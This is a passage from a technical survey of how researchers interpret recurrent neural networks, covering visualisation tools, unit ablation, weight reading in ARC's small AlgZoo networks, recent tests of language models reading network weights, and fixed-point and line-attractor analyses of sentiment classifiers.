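For newspaper text, they used a two-layer LSTM with 650 units per layer, trained only to predict the next word. When they selected "a very marked improvement", all the matches they showed were noun phrases, though with different first words. When they selected "has invited", the start of a verb phrase, the matches were mostly verb phrases. Outside the tool, they also recorded which units were on for every noun and verb phrase in an annotated part of the text. When they plotted these patterns in two dimensions, the noun phrases and verb phrases formed largely separate groups. This is their strongest result on language because it includes the phrases that a search would leave out, although they give no figure for how well the groups separate.

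A genomics researcher used LSTMVis on a network that predicts where proteins bind to DNA. Without needing to know what any unit meant, the researcher noticed that one layer was using very few of its units and that another showed the effects of a badly aligned convolutional layer.

For their user study, Strobelt and colleagues tracked use of the tool after releasing it in June 2016. The website had about 5,600 visitors in its first week, and after 300 days more than 95 programmers had copied the code to modify it. Only about 10% of users tried the online demonstration, and most of those stayed with the examples from the introductory video. These numbers show interest in the tool but don't measure whether people reached correct conclusions with it.

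### Grouping units with the words that change them

Ming and colleagues designed RNNVis for cases where single units are hard to interpret. It first computes the average change that each word causes in each unit, called the expected response. For an LSTM, they measure the change in the memory cells. These values form a large table with a row for each word and a column for each unit. Co-clustering then groups the rows and columns at the same time, matching each group of words with a group of units that responds strongly to them.

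The tool draws a group of words as a word cloud and a group of units as a "memory chip" made of small squares. A line joins word group $W$ to unit group $H$, and its width depends on their average response:

$$e(W,H) = \frac{1}{|W|\,|H|}\sum_{w \in W}\sum_{j \in H} s_j(w)$$

Here $s_j(w)$ is the expected response of unit $j$ to word $w$. It can be negative, so the responses of two units in the same group cancel out if they go in opposite directions. In one small LSTM, for example, units 48 and 123 both responded to verbs such as "buy" and "sell", but with opposite signs. LSTMVis has a related limitation, since a positive threshold would select only the unit whose value rises.

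That LSTM had two layers of 200 units and was trained only to predict the next word of newspaper text. With ten groups, the tool put "with", "for", "by" and "as" in one word cloud and "would", "could", "should" and "will" in another. A third cloud mixed adjectives with words such as "her" and "its", which also come before nouns. The groups therefore reflect how words are used in a sentence, although the network had no grammatical labels to learn from.

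Ming and colleagues then compared networks that each had two layers of 600 units. The units in a plain recurrent network changed much more at each word than those in an LSTM, which fits the LSTM's longer memory. A GRU's responses looked closer to the LSTM's, and they suggested that this could explain why GRUs and LSTMs perform similarly. Their own GRU and LSTM did not perform similarly, however. The LSTM had a perplexity of 93.5, against 116.4 for the GRU and 119.9 for the plain network.

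RNNVis was more useful for finding a fault. Ming and colleagues trained a GRU with 50 units to classify restaurant reviews as positive or negative, and it classified 88.6% of the test reviews correctly. The tool divided the words cleanly into a positive and a negative cloud, but strong negative words such as "bad" and "worst" were missing. Their absence prompted the expert using the tool to check the data, which contained about three positive reviews for every negative one. After the team balanced the data and retrained the network, the missing words appeared and accuracy rose to 91.9%. Counting the labels would also have revealed the imbalance.

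The experts in these two case studies co-wrote the paper. Ming and colleagues also interviewed four outside researchers, who explored both versions of the review classifier and guessed which was more accurate. All four guessed correctly, which would happen by chance about one time in sixteen. Nobody guessed without the tool, so the interviews do not show how much it helped. One of the four initially mistook the memory chips for layers of the network.

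### A hidden state laid out like a game board

A hidden state is much easier to draw when its units have positions. In a convolutional recurrent network, small sliding filters replace the large weight matrices, so the hidden state keeps the layout of the input. It consists of channels, each a grid with one unit for every position. If the input is a game board, a channel can be drawn over the board.

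In *Path Channels and Plan Extension Kernels*, Taufeeque, Tucker and colleagues (2025) studied a network of this kind that plays Sokoban, a puzzle in which the player pushes boxes around a walled grid until each one stands on a target. The player cannot pull boxes, so one wrong push can make the puzzle unsolvable. The network has three layers with 32 channels each and runs through all three layers three times before every move. It learned by trial and error on 10-by-10 boards, with rewards for solving them and no instruction in planning ahead.

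Taufeeque and colleagues looked at all 96 channels and labelled 75 of them.

| Channels | Number | What an active square indicates |
|---|---|---|
| Box movement | 20 | A box will leave this square in the channel's direction |
| Agent movement | 10 | The player's figure will leave this square in that direction |
| Combined | 29 | Future moves in two or more directions |
| Next action | 8 | The move about to be made |
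| Entity | 8 | Mainly a target, sometimes a box or the figure |
| Unlabelled | 21 | No clear pattern |

In a typical picture, a "down" channel is active on two squares, one below the other, and a "right" channel is active on the next two. Together they trace the path of a box to its target. Taufeeque and colleagues call the box, agent and combined channels the path channels. Some cover roughly the next ten moves, and others cover moves up to about fifty steps ahead. If two boxes will cross the same square in different directions, the later push appears in a long-term channel until the earlier one is over, then moves to a short-term channel.

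Labelling every channel removes one problem with the coloured cells, because readers can see how many channels made no sense. The labels still differ in quality. Taufeeque and colleagues tried to predict each channel's activity from the current positions and the future moves. The correlation between predicted and actual activity was 66% for box-movement channels, 48% for combined channels and 40% for unlabelled ones, so the "combined" label is not much more informative than no label.

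### Testing the labels and reading the kernels

Taufeeque and colleagues also tested the labels by changing the channels. They first erased what chosen channels had carried over from earlier steps, while letting the network recompute those channels from its latest input. Doing this to the 59 path channels lowered the share of levels solved by 57.6%, compared with 10.5% for the other 37 channels. To compare equal numbers of channels, they repeated the test on 37 path channels chosen at random and still found a drop of 41.3%.

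They then edited channels to change the figure's next move. Editing the box and agent channels together succeeded 88.1% of the time. Editing the agent channels alone succeeded 53.2% of the time, partly because they do not matter while the figure is pushing a box. Edits based on earlier probes, which read the plan from a weighted mixture of channels, succeeded 82.5% of the time for boxes and 20.7% for the figure. Taufeeque and colleagues think the probes also gave weight to channels that merely correlate with the plan.

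The layout of the channels also makes the weights between them readable. Kernels, which are 3 by 3 grids of weights, join each pair of channels. In a kernel that joins "right" channels, an active square adds activity to the square on its right, where a box would be after the push. Other kernels extend a path backwards from the target. Kernels between channels of different directions add turns, but they are weaker, so a path tends to go straight until something blocks it. Taufeeque and colleagues conclude that the kernels encode how each move changes a position, which is part of a model of the game's rules.

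Walls and other obstacles produce negative activity. The same kernels spread it back along the path, which erases the last few squares and lets another route grow. To test this, Taufeeque and colleagues made the negative values at a wall positive on one large board, and the network's path then ran through the wall. They repeated the edit across 512 levels, in cases where a path had suddenly weakened next to a negative square. The edit prevented the weakening in 85.1% of cases for long-term channels but only 48.9% for short-term ones. Short-term channels also turn negative because channels for different directions suppress each other on the same square until one remains.

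Reading the kernels also led to a prediction that the pictures alone would not have suggested. Each application of a kernel extends a path by one square, so a short path usually wins because it is finished first. Taufeeque and colleagues started the network with two partly drawn paths, one 13 squares long and one 7, each two squares from completion. The longer path won, but the shorter one won when the longer had three squares left instead of two.

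The kernels also show that the network fails on large boards because activity fades as a path grows longer. Multiplying the kernels that update the hidden state by 1.2 let the network solve one level enlarged to 40 by 40 squares. The paper's main text gives the factor as 1.4, but its appendix shows the network stuck in a loop at that value.

Four more networks, trained from different random starting points, developed the same kinds of channels and kernels. An automatic method found 28 to 36 box and agent channels in each, compared with 38 in the original. All five networks represent a path in the same way, though the channel numbers differ.

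Some of the network's behaviour remains unexplained. It sometimes pushes one box part of the way, moves another and then returns to the first, and the labelled channels do not show how it switches between boxes. Moving the figure by one square, or slightly changing the shape of an obstacle, can also change which path the network chooses for no apparent reason.

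## Testing what a unit does by removing it and by reading its weights

A hidden unit that tracks a property of the text, such as Karpathy and colleagues' quotation cell, may still have almost no effect on the network's predictions. To find out, a researcher can ablate the unit, which means removing it or holding it at a fixed value, and measure how the output changes. A researcher can also work out what the unit must do by reading the weights into and out of it.

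### A unit that tracks sentiment

In *Learning to Generate Reviews and Discovering Sentiment*, Radford, Jozefowicz and Sutskever (2017) trained a variant of the LSTM on 82 million Amazon product reviews. The network had one layer of 4,096 units and learned only to predict the next byte, which in English text is nearly always one character. Training took about a month on four graphics processors and used no labels marking whether a review was favourable.

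Radford and colleagues then had the network read each review to the end and trained a simple linear classifier on the final values of its memory cells to label the review as positive or negative. On sentences from film reviews, the classifier was right 91.8% of the time, compared with 90.2% for the best earlier system, and it needed only a dozen labelled examples to match some older methods. The classifier's training included a penalty on the total size of its weights, which pushes the weights of unhelpful units to zero. The penalty helped most when there were few labels, which suggested that only a few of the 4,096 units mattered. When they compared the units' contributions, they found that one contributed much more than the others.

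On a set of longer film reviews, this unit's final values formed two separate humps, one for positive reviews and one for negative. A single cut-off between them classified 92.30% of the test reviews correctly, compared with 92.88% for a classifier that used all 4,096 units. Radford and colleagues concluded that this unit's value held almost everything the network retained about sentiment.

They also fixed the unit's value at 1 or −1 at every step while the network wrote reviews. At 1 it produced lines such as "Best hammock ever!", and at −1 it mostly produced complaints about broken or badly fitting products. Some of the negative samples also contained praise, perhaps because the training data had over five times as many five-star reviews as one-star reviews. Changing the unit changed the output, so the network does use it when writing. It is less clear how reliably the unit's value sets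 the sentiment, because the evidence is a page of samples with no count of how many had the intended sentiment.

Donnelly and Roegiest (2019), in *On Interpretability and Feature Representations*, re-examined the sentiment unit and disputed its importance. Removing the unit barely affected how well a classifier detected sentiment, and sometimes improved it. A classifier that used 100 random units did better than one that used the sentiment unit.

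The comparison of 92.30% with 92.88% therefore shows that one unit is enough to classify most reviews, but not that the other 4,095 lack the information. If ten units each held a copy of the sentiment, any one of them would score almost as well as all ten, and removing one would not lower the accuracy. The re-analysis does not contradict the steering samples, because it tests a classifier that reads the network's final state, while the samples test what the network writes. One unit can influence the writing even if many others carry the same information.

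Donnelly and Roegiest also found that the final state is especially sensitive to the end of a text. Radford and colleagues had suspected that the network relied mostly on the last few sentences, because their method did relatively worse on whole documents than on sentences. A label such as "the sentiment of the review" may therefore be too broad for a unit that mostly tracks the sentiment of the most recent text.

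### Two units that carry grammatical number

Lakretz, Kruszewski and colleagues (2019), in *The emergence of number and syntax units in LSTM language models*, removed every unit of a network in turn instead of starting from one that looked interesting. The network was an LSTM language model with two layers of 650 units, which another group had trained on Wikipedia. They tested subject-verb agreement. After "the boy near the cars", for example, the network should give "greets" a higher probability than "greet", even though the nearest noun is plural. They generated 600 sentences for each combination of sentence structure and grammatical number, and counted how often the correct form got the higher probability. Guessing would be correct 50% of the time.

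They then repeated the tests with each of the 1,300 units fixed at zero, one at a time. Only two units, both in the second layer, consistently brought accuracy down to about chance when fixed at zero on the hard sentences, where the noun in between differs in number from the subject. The table gives the accuracies, with a dash where accuracy fell by less than 10%.

| Example | Intact | Without unit 776 | Without unit 988 |
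|---|---|---|---|
| The boy near the cars greets | 87.2% | – | 54.2% |
| The boys near the car greet | 92.0% | 48.0% | – |
| The boys near the cars greet | 99.0% | 78.3% | – |
| The boy near the cars kindly greets | 91.2% | – | 54.0% |
| The boys near the car kindly greet | 99.2% | 63.7% | – |
| The boys near Pat greet | 68.9% | 39.9% | – |
| Sentences from real text | 93.9% | 75.3% | – |

Unit 776 matters only when the subject is plural, and unit 988 only when it is singular. The researchers wrote their own sentences because they would have missed unit 988 if they had used only an existing test set of natural sentences. Removing the unit had little effect on that set (last row).

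Lakretz and colleagues next examined the two units' gates. The singular unit's input gate opens at a singular subject and closes before the next noun arrives. Its forget gate then stays close to 1, and its output gate opens just before the verb, much as in a hand-written cell for tracking parentheses. The plural unit does the same for plural subjects. The weights from both units to the output layer are also consistent with this role, because they have one sign for singular verbs and the opposite sign for plural verbs.

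Neither removal affected accuracy on short sentences such as "the boy greets the guy", so the network must also store number elsewhere. To find out where, Lakretz and colleagues trained a linear classifier to read the subject's number from all the other units when the subject appeared, then applied it to later words. It worked for a few words and then was consistently wrong around the second noun, because those units had switched to that noun's number. The researchers identified ten such short-range units. Removing all ten together lowered accuracy on the easy sentences more than removing random sets of ten did.

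The two long-range units almost always held the right grammatical number, even when the network predicted the wrong verb. Lakretz and colleagues suggest that the short-range units may have outweighed them in those cases, but did not test this.

### From removal to the weights behind it

Ablation shows that the singular unit holds its value past "cars", but not what keeps its gates closed. To find out, Lakretz and colleagues looked for units that track sentence structure. They fitted a linear model that predicts, from the hidden state, how many phrases are still open at each word. The model explained 85% of the variation, and a few units had unusually large weights in it. One of them, unit 1150, rises from the subject to the verb and drops sharply afterwards, even when another verb comes in between.

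The weights from unit 1150 to the two number units are among the most extreme that those units receive. The weights into their forget gates are positive, 8.1 and 11.2 standard deviations above the average incoming weight, and the weights into their input gates are negative, 16.2 and 7.2 standard deviations below it. So while unit 1150 is positive, it pushes both number units to keep their stored values and ignore new nouns. When it turns negative after the verb, it pushes them to accept a new value.

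This explains much more than a coloured passage does, because the weights show what causes the gates to behave as they do. Removing all the structure-tracking units together also hurt accuracy on most of the hard sentences. The account of unit 1150 is less certain. Removing it alone in the one-at-a-time test did not consistently reduce accuracy to chance, so other units can probably hold the gates in position too.

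Removing units one at a time finds only those that nothing else can replace. Hasani, Amini and colleagues (2018), in *Response Characterization for Auditing Cell Dynamics in Long Short-term Memory Networks*, give some indication of how this limitation grows with network size. They isolated single cells from trained LSTMs, kept only each cell's own input and recurrent weights, and fed it a sudden step or a sine wave. They expected the cells with the strongest responses to matter most to the network, and tested this by removing the cells of four 128-cell networks one by one.

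In the networks trained on handwritten digits and on carbon dioxide levels, removing strongly responding cells did more damage on average. In a network that predicted protein structure, the error stayed about the same whichever cell was removed. When Hasani and colleagues trained larger networks on the same data, each cell's response to the sine wave shrank roughly in proportion to 1/N, where N is the number of cells. If each cell's influence shrinks in the same way, finding no effect from removing one cell in a large network is weak evidence that the cell does nothing.

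Their isolated cells also receive no input from the rest of the network. Unit 988, if isolated this way, would lose the weights from unit 1150 that control its gates. Explaining a unit from its weights eventually requires accounting for the other units that feed it.

### A network small enough to work through by hand

In principle, someone could do this for a whole network if it were small enough. *AlgZoo* is a collection of recurrent networks and transformers with 8 to 1,408 parameters, trained on simple tasks. The Alignment Research Center (ARC), which looks for ways to derive a network's behaviour mathematically from its weights, released it in January 2026. The networks ARC has studied longest read a list of numbers and report the position of the second-largest.

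They are plain recurrent networks with no gates:

$$h_{t+1} = \mathrm{ReLU}(W^{hh} h_t + W^{hi} x_t), \qquad \text{outputs} = W^{oh} h_n$$

ReLU replaces negative values with zero. The hidden state starts at zero, and after reading the last of the $n$ numbers, the network gives one output for each position. Its answer is the position with the largest output.

For two numbers, two hidden units are enough. ARC found weights that always give the right answer:

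$$W^{hi}=\begin{pmatrix}+1\\-1\end{pmatrix},\quad W^{hh}=\begin{pmatrix}-1&+1\\+1&-1\end{pmatrix},\quad W^{oh}=\begin{pmatrix}+1&-1\\-1&+1\end{pmatrix}$$

Take the input (0.3, 1.2).

- The first number contributes (0.3, −0.3), and ReLU turns this into the state (0.3, 0).
- At the second number, the old state contributes (−0.3, 0.3) and the input contributes (1.2, −1.2). The sum is (0.9, −0.9), so the new state is (0.9, 0).
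- The outputs are (0.9, −0.9). The first is larger, so the network picks the first position, where the smaller number is.

The same steps show why it never fails. A ReLU unit cannot output a negative number, so the network splits the first number $x_0$ between two units, one for its positive part and one for its negative part. The recurrent weights recombine the parts and contribute $(-x_0, x_0)$ at the next step. The final outputs are then $x_1 - x_0$ and $x_0 - x_1$, and the first output is larger exactly when $x_1 > x_0$.

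### Where the error rate of 1 in 13,000 comes from

The trained version has the same ten adjustable weights, and it makes a mistake on about one in 13,000 inputs. ARC rescaled its units to compare it with the hand-built network. Multiplying the weights into a ReLU unit by a positive constant and dividing the weights out of it by the same constant leaves the outputs unchanged, so the two input weights can be made +1 and −1. All the other weights then have the same signs as in the hand-built network, but different sizes.

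If the two numbers are well apart or have different signs, only one unit is active at the end, and the signs of its output weights guarantee the right answer. If they are close together and have the same sign, both units are active, and the difference between the second output and the first is

$$\Delta = a_0 x_0 - a_1 x_1$$

If $a_0$ and $a_1$ were equal, the network would always be right here too. In the trained network, they differ by about one part in $2^{11}$, or 2,048, so the network changes its answer at a line with a slightly different slope from the true boundary, $x_0 = x_1$. It is wrong for inputs between the two lines.

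At 45 degrees, changing a slope by 1/2,048 turns the line by half that many radians. There are two wedges between the lines, one where both numbers are positive and one where both are negative, so together they cover an angle of about 1/2,048. ARC draws the two numbers independently from a standard normal distribution, which makes every direction equally likely. The error rate is the wedges' share of a full circle:

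$$\frac{1}{2\pi \times 2^{11}} \approx \frac{1}{13{,}000}$$

This is very close to the measured rate, and it took only a few calculations. Measuring such a rare error by running the network on random inputs would take tens of thousands of runs.

### What ARC counts as an explanation

ARC calls this kind of result a mechanistic estimate, meaning an estimate of a network's performance deduced from its structure rather than generalised from test runs. A mechanistic estimate can still be poor. For example, one could guess that a network choosing among ten positions has an accuracy of 10% without looking at its weights.

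ARC therefore judges an estimate by its average squared error for a given amount of computing, and compares it with random sampling, which also improves with more computing. It also has a stricter test, called surprise accounting, for whether an explanation amounts to full understanding. Every check that could have come out otherwise adds to the explanation's surprise, measured in bits, as does anything about the accuracy that it doesn't explain. The total should be no larger than the number of bits of optimisation used to select the network. A higher total would mean that the explanation treats some facts with a common cause as coincidences.

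For the ten-parameter network, the signs of the ten weights and the sizes of the four recurrent ones account for 14 bits. Comparing the coefficients in the four regions where only one unit is active adds 4 bits. The near-equality of $a_0$ and $a_1$ is much more surprising, and adds 11 bits for each of the two regions where it holds. ARC considers it plausible that training supplied about as many bits as this total of 40, and so regards the network as fully understood. Nobody has measured how many bits training supplied, so this conclusion depends partly on judgement.

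ARC concedes that it more or less checked every region one by one. This soon becomes impossible for longer lists, because the number of regions grows exponentially with the list's length. The researchers used approximate symmetries to reduce the work for a 32-parameter network that reads three numbers and is 98.5% accurate. They roughly matched the efficiency of sampling and believe they more or less understand the network. The analysis also let them build a better version by hand that is 99.99% accurate.

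### Five units of a 432-parameter network

The next network that ARC studied closely has 16 hidden units and 432 parameters. It takes ten numbers as input and is right 95.3% of the time. For this network, ARC went back to asking what individual units compute.

After rescaling, units 2 and 4 receive almost nothing from the other 14. Their updates are approximately

$$u_2' = \mathrm{ReLU}(u_2 + u_4), \qquad u_4' = \mathrm{ReLU}(x - u_2 - u_4)$$

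where $x$ is the newest number. Write $m$ for the sum $u_2 + u_4$ before the update. It is never negative, so the new value of unit 2 is simply $m$. The new value of unit 4 is $x - m$ if $x$ is larger than $m$ and zero otherwise, which is the same as $\max(x, m) - m$. The two new values add up to $\max(x, m)$. The sum starts at zero and at each step becomes the larger of itself and the newest number, so it is always the largest number so far, or zero if none has been positive. Unit 2 takes over this sum one step later. It holds the running maximum of everything except the newest number, and unit 4 holds the amount by which the newest number raised it.

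With the inputs 0.3, 1.2 and 0.5, unit 2 takes the values 0, 0.3 and 1.2, and unit 4 takes the values 0.3, 0.9 and 0. Their sums at each step are 0.3, 1.2 and 1.2.

Three more units build on this pair. Each computes a maximum and subtracts the newest number from it. Unit 7 uses the maximum of all the numbers so far, unit 6 leaves out the number before the newest, and unit 1 leaves out the one before that. A "leave-one-out" maximum is useful because it equals the overall maximum unless the omitted number was the largest, in which case it equals the second-largest. ARC extended the idea to all ten positions and hand-built a network with 22 hidden units that is 99% accurate.

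The account covers only these five units. Most of the other eleven have many substantial connections, so ARC could not separate them into small groups. The hand-built network has more units than the trained one, and most of the trained units have no known counterpart in it. Each formula is also approximate, and the errors matter more for units that depend on several others. ARC has not been able to use what it knows about the five units to estimate the 95.3% accuracy. It has issued an open challenge to find a method that estimates this accuracy as efficiently as sampling does.

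Several readers began studying the network within days and published partial results. One found that units 1, 6, 7 and 8 closely follow a linear function of the largest number so far, the second-largest, and the time since the largest appeared. Another removed units one at a time and found that almost every removal badly hurt accuracy. Because this small network depends on nearly all its units, ablation could not single any out, though it had singled out two of the 1,300 units in the Wikipedia network.

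The same reader set every input except the two largest to zero, and accuracy rose to 100%. The hidden state then moved along a spiral, and the output weights converted its position on the spiral into a position in the list. A smaller correction depended on whether the largest number came before or after the second-largest. This describes the network as a whole better than an account of the five units does, but much of it comes from watching the network run. To meet the challenge, someone would have to derive these patterns from the weights. The reader has since worked out which ReLU units are active after each large input, which reduces the remaining steps to ordinary matrix multiplication. No one appears to have published an estimate that matches sampling.

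### Language models that read weights

In November 2026, researchers began to report that large language models could do some of this work. In *Sparks of Weight-Space Programming*, Takehi, Teoh and colleagues (2026) gave OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra the 17,253 weights of a small game-playing network, without any tools. It identified the game as Breakout with 99% confidence. It also wrote the weights of new game-playing networks from scratch, and raised a small language model's score on a mathematics test from 7.9% to 48.1% by changing 0.016% of the smaller model's weights.

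The reading result is less impressive than it looks. Goedecke (2026), in *LLMs are not superhuman at reading and writing neural network weights*, pointed out that the inputs had labels such as "agent" and "moving objects" and that each belonged to a square of the game's grid. Three lines of code turn the first layer of weights into a picture in which a person could recognise several of the games. Maier (2026), in *Weight-Space Programming*, noted that some experiments covered thousands of trials but others rested on three or four correct answers.

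In *Generalization, Explainability and Limitation of Weight-Space Programming*, Sharifi-Zarchi and Bahmani (2026) ran a much larger test that included recurrent networks. GPT-6 Astra could write programs to analyse the weights and could run each network up to 50 times, but could not train anything. It passed 1,218 of 1,461 instances.

In one task, GPT-6 Astra had to find how long each output of a recurrent network takes to repeat. The researchers had built the network from counters, using 23 ReLU units and no input. In one instance, two counters with periods of 152 and 428 steps coincide every 16,264 steps, and each coincidence advances a chain of further counters. The last output repeats only after 26,966,815,349,760 steps, while a permitted run covered 1,024. The model read the counters from the weights and calculated the periods with modular arithmetic. It was right in all 20 instances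 without running the network. In another task, it rewrote counting networks as GRUs whose outputs stayed accurate for up to about a million steps, and all 40 attempts passed.

Researchers had used a program to write the weights of these networks. Across the whole test, GPT-6 Astra passed all 478 instances with weights made this way, even where the researchers had shuffled and rescaled the units to hide the design. Of its 243 failures, 241 involved trained weights. Among the instances with trained weights, it failed 31% of those where the answer depended on data it had not seen and 6% of the rest. The tasks it failed most often all concerned image networks. In the failures that Sharifi-Zarchi and Bahmani examined, it had usually relied on an assumption about the network that it had not properly checked.

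A task with partly trained recurrent networks shows that a model can pass without understanding the trained units. GPT-6 Astra had to merge two GRUs of 64 units each into one smaller GRU, and it passed all 70 instances. In each network, training had set about 16 units, and the researchers had designed the other 48 or so to behave almost linearly. GPT-6 Astra worked out that the designed units in both networks shared the same signals and compressed those units into about 16. It copied the trained units unchanged.

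Newer models have narrowed the gap on trained weights. Sharifi-Zarchi and Bahmani took 30 instances from the tasks on which GPT-6 Astra had done worst and gave them to seven other models. GPT-6.2 Astra passed 29, and its predecessor passed 13. On the 15 instances that depended on unseen photographs, the score rose from 1 to 14. Choosing tasks the older model did badly on exaggerates the improvement somewhat, but cannot account for a jump of that size.

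Trained weights also make it harder to tell whether a language model is reading them or guessing. In *Can an LLM Actually Reason and Program about Neural Network's Weights*, Ahmed (2026) gave Claude Opus 5.5, a model from Anthropic, the weights of small image classifiers but no tools. It correctly named a well-known dataset, CIFAR-10, and found the output weights that separate vehicles from animals. When Ahmed reordered the outputs, it still found the two groups, but every pair of classes it named was wrong because it was relying on the dataset's usual order. It also guessed CIFAR-10, with 45% confidence, after Ahmed scrambled the weights. The networks were convolutional and most tests were run only once, so the results do not show how well such a model would read a trained recurrent network.

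The networks that language models write also differ from trained ones. *Compiling Known Rules into Compact Neural Agents* (2026) describes them as programs in the form of a network. In 21 transformers that language models had written for other researchers, 99% of the parameters were exactly zero, and most of the rest were small integers or powers of two. A game-playing network written by a language model lost most of its success after one ordinary training update.

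The counter network has about 650 weights, more than ARC's 432, and GPT-6 Astra solved it exactly. ARC's network would be a stricter test of reading recurrent weights because all its weights were learned in training. Its accuracy is determined by those weights and the known distribution of its inputs, so familiarity with a dataset would not help.

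## Following the whole hidden state through time

The fullest description of ARC's 432-parameter network came from tracking its whole hidden state as it moved along a spiral, not from labelling individual units. This approach also suits larger networks with few readable units, because a network can store a property in a combination of units that no single unit represents.

For example, suppose a network has two units and, without input, each unit's new value is 0.745 times its own old value plus 0.245 times the other's. If we looked only at a unit's weight to itself, we would expect its value to halve in a little over two steps. The difference between the units halves at every step, but their sum shrinks by only 1% per step, since 0.745 + 0.245 = 0.99, and takes about 69 steps to halve ($0.99^{69} \approx 0.50$). The network therefore has a long memory in the sum of its units, which we can't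 detect from either unit's weight to itself.

### Principal components and clusters

A hidden state with 200 units is a point in a 200-dimensional space, and it traces a path through that space as the network reads a text. Researchers often draw this path using principal component analysis, which finds the direction in which the recorded states vary most, then the direction at right angles to it with the most remaining variation, and so on. Plotting the states along the first two directions gives a two-dimensional view of the path. This plot can mislead because it leaves out directions in which the states vary little but which may still have a large effect on the output.

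K-means clustering summarises each state with a label instead of coordinates. The researcher chooses the number of clusters, $k$, and the algorithm starts with $k$ centres. It assigns every state to the nearest centre, moves each centre to the average of its states, and repeats until the assignments stop changing. Colouring each character by its cluster summarises the whole hidden state, whereas Karpathy and colleagues' coloured passages showed one cell. Krakovna and Doshi-Velez coloured text by cluster to compare an LSTM with an HMM.

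The algorithm always returns $k$ clusters, even if the states are spread evenly along a line and any boundary between them is arbitrary. The silhouette score helps to detect this. For each state, it compares the average distance $a$ to the rest of its own cluster with the average distance $b$ to the nearest other cluster:

$$s = \frac{b-a}{\max(a,b)}$$

A score near 1 means the state is well inside its cluster, and a score near 0 means it is on a boundary.

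### Finding states that the network leaves unchanged

These pictures show where the hidden state goes but not why it goes there. Sussillo and Barak (2012), in *Opening the Black Box*, proposed starting from the fixed points, where an update does not move the state. Near a fixed point, an approximately linear rule describes how the state moves, and linear rules are much easier to analyse. If $F(h,x)$ is the network's update for state $h$ and input $x$, the method has four steps:

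1. Hold the input constant, usually at zero, and collect many hidden states that the network visits during its task.
2. Starting from each one, change $h$ gradually to reduce $q(h) = \frac{1}{2}\lVert F(h,x) - h \rVert^2$, half the squared distance that one update would move the state. The weights stay as they are.
3. Keep the results where $q$ is zero or very small.
4. At each of these points, compute the matrix $J$ of derivatives of the new state with respect to the old one, and find its eigenvalues.

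Running the network until it settles would find only stable fixed points. Minimising $q$ also finds saddle points, which attract the state from most directions and push it away along a few, and slow points, where the state drifts so little that they are effectively fixed for the length of the task.

Near a fixed point $h^*$ for zero input, the update is approximately

$$h_t - h^* \approx J\,(h_{t-1} - h^*) + B\,x_t$$

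where $B$ contains the derivatives with respect to the input. An eigenvector of $J$ is a direction in which the update only stretches or shrinks a displacement, and the eigenvalue is the factor. In the two-unit example, the sum changes along a direction with eigenvalue 0.99 and the difference along one with eigenvalue 0.5. A displacement grows if the eigenvalue is above 1, and complex eigenvalues make the state rotate.

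Sussillo and Barak tried this on a network of 1,000 units that had to store three independent bits. A brief pulse of +1 or −1 on one of three inputs set the matching bit, and the network had to hold it until the next pulse on that input. Starting from 600 states, they found 26 fixed points. Eight were stable, one for each combination of bits, and most of the others were saddle points with one unstable direction.

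To check that the network used the saddles, they took one transition between two memories and gradually raised the strength of the pulse. With each stronger pulse, the state came closer to a saddle before falling back, until one pulse carried it over to the other memory. The saddle therefore marks how strong a pulse must be to change the bit. The method also found two fixed points with four unstable directions, which had no obvious use, so not everything it finds helps explain how the network performs the task.

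### Adding up sentiment along a line

Maheswaranathan, Williams and colleagues (2019) applied the method to text in *Reverse engineering recurrent networks for sentiment classification reveals line attractor dynamics*. They trained plain recurrent networks, GRUs, LSTMs and update-gate RNNs (a simpler gated design) to label reviews as positive or negative. For comparison, they trained a bag-of-words model, whose input records which words a review contains but not their order. The table gives the test accuracies.

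| Data | Bag of words | Plain RNN | Update-gate RNN | GRU | LSTM |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Yelp reviews | 93.4% | 93.0% | 95.7% | 95.8% | 95.1% |
| IMDB film reviews | 88.5% | 87.1% | 88.0% | 86.9% | 86.9% |
| Sentences from film reviews | 79.7% | 78.1% | 77.7% | 80.3% | 80.1% |

In the LSTM trained on Yelp, two or three principal components covered about 90% of the variation in the hidden state. Before training, the states spread over many more dimensions. When the researchers stopped the input, the state almost stopped changing within a few steps. They found about 500 approximate fixed points, which lay along a slightly curved line. Words such as "amazing" pushed the state towards one end and words such as "horrible" towards the other, while neutral words barely moved it.

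Such a line is called a line attractor. The state returns to it from the side but stays wherever it is along it, so its position can store a running total. The linear rule shows how a word $x$ enters that total. After $k$ further steps, the word's remaining effect on the hidden state is

$$\sum_a \lambda_a^k \, r_a \, (\ell_a^\top B x)$$

The number in brackets is how much of the word's push goes into direction $a$. The factor $\lambda_a^k$ is the share that survives, and $r_a$ is the direction in which the network stores that share. For the slowest direction, $\lambda$ was close to 1, the number in brackets had opposite signs for positive and negative words, and $r$ pointed along the line. The output weights also pointed along the line, so the network's answer could be computed from the position.

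An effect in the slowest direction took about 1,000 words to fall to 37% of its size, while an effect in either of the next two directions took about 100. An average Yelp review has about 175 words, so by the end of one, the first word would keep about 84% of its effect in the slowest direction but only about 17% in the next two.

If Radford and colleagues' network similarly stores sentiment as a position along a line that involves many units, that would explain why Donnelly and Roegiest could remove its sentiment unit with so little effect. The position could still be read from almost any large sample of the remaining units.

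The linear rule predicted the LSTM's next state with an error of about 10% of the size of the whole state, which may be large compared with the change that one word causes. The errors added up over many steps. Maheswaranathan and colleagues replaced the LSTM with its linearised version, which classified reviews much worse. A linear model that they trained directly was only about 3% worse than the LSTM. A linear rule can therefore do the task well, but the one they derived from the LSTM is too inaccurate to replace it.

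They found a similar line in nearly all the networks, though the plain network trained on Yelp also oscillated. This agreement across designs is less surprising given the table, which shows that counting positive and negative words is almost enough for these tasks. On IMDB, the bag-of-words model beat every network.

The gated networks' advantage on Yelp probably comes from phrases such as "not bad", which a running total gets wrong. Maheswaranathan and Sussillo (2020) studied this in *How recurrent networks implement contextual processing in sentiment analysis*, using an artificial task in which "extremely" strengthened the next word and "not" reversed the next four. The trained GRU had the same kind of line. It also had directions in which the effect of each modifier soon faded, at different speeds for the two words.

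### More than two classes

With more classes, the line becomes a surface or a solid. In *The geometry of integration in text classification RNNs*, Aitken, Ramasesh and colleagues (2020) found that networks sorting news articles into three topics kept their hidden states in a flat, roughly equilateral triangle of near-fixed points. A word such as "football" moved the state towards the sports corner. Four topics gave a tetrahedron, and in tests on artificial data with up to ten classes, the shape had one dimension fewer than the number of classes.

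The softmax accounts for the missing dimension. Adding the same amount to every class's score leaves the probabilities unchanged, so only the differences between scores matter. Three scores have two independent differences. No dimension was lost when each label was a separate yes-or-no decision. For example, a network that tagged comments for admiration and approval used two dimensions for the two labels.

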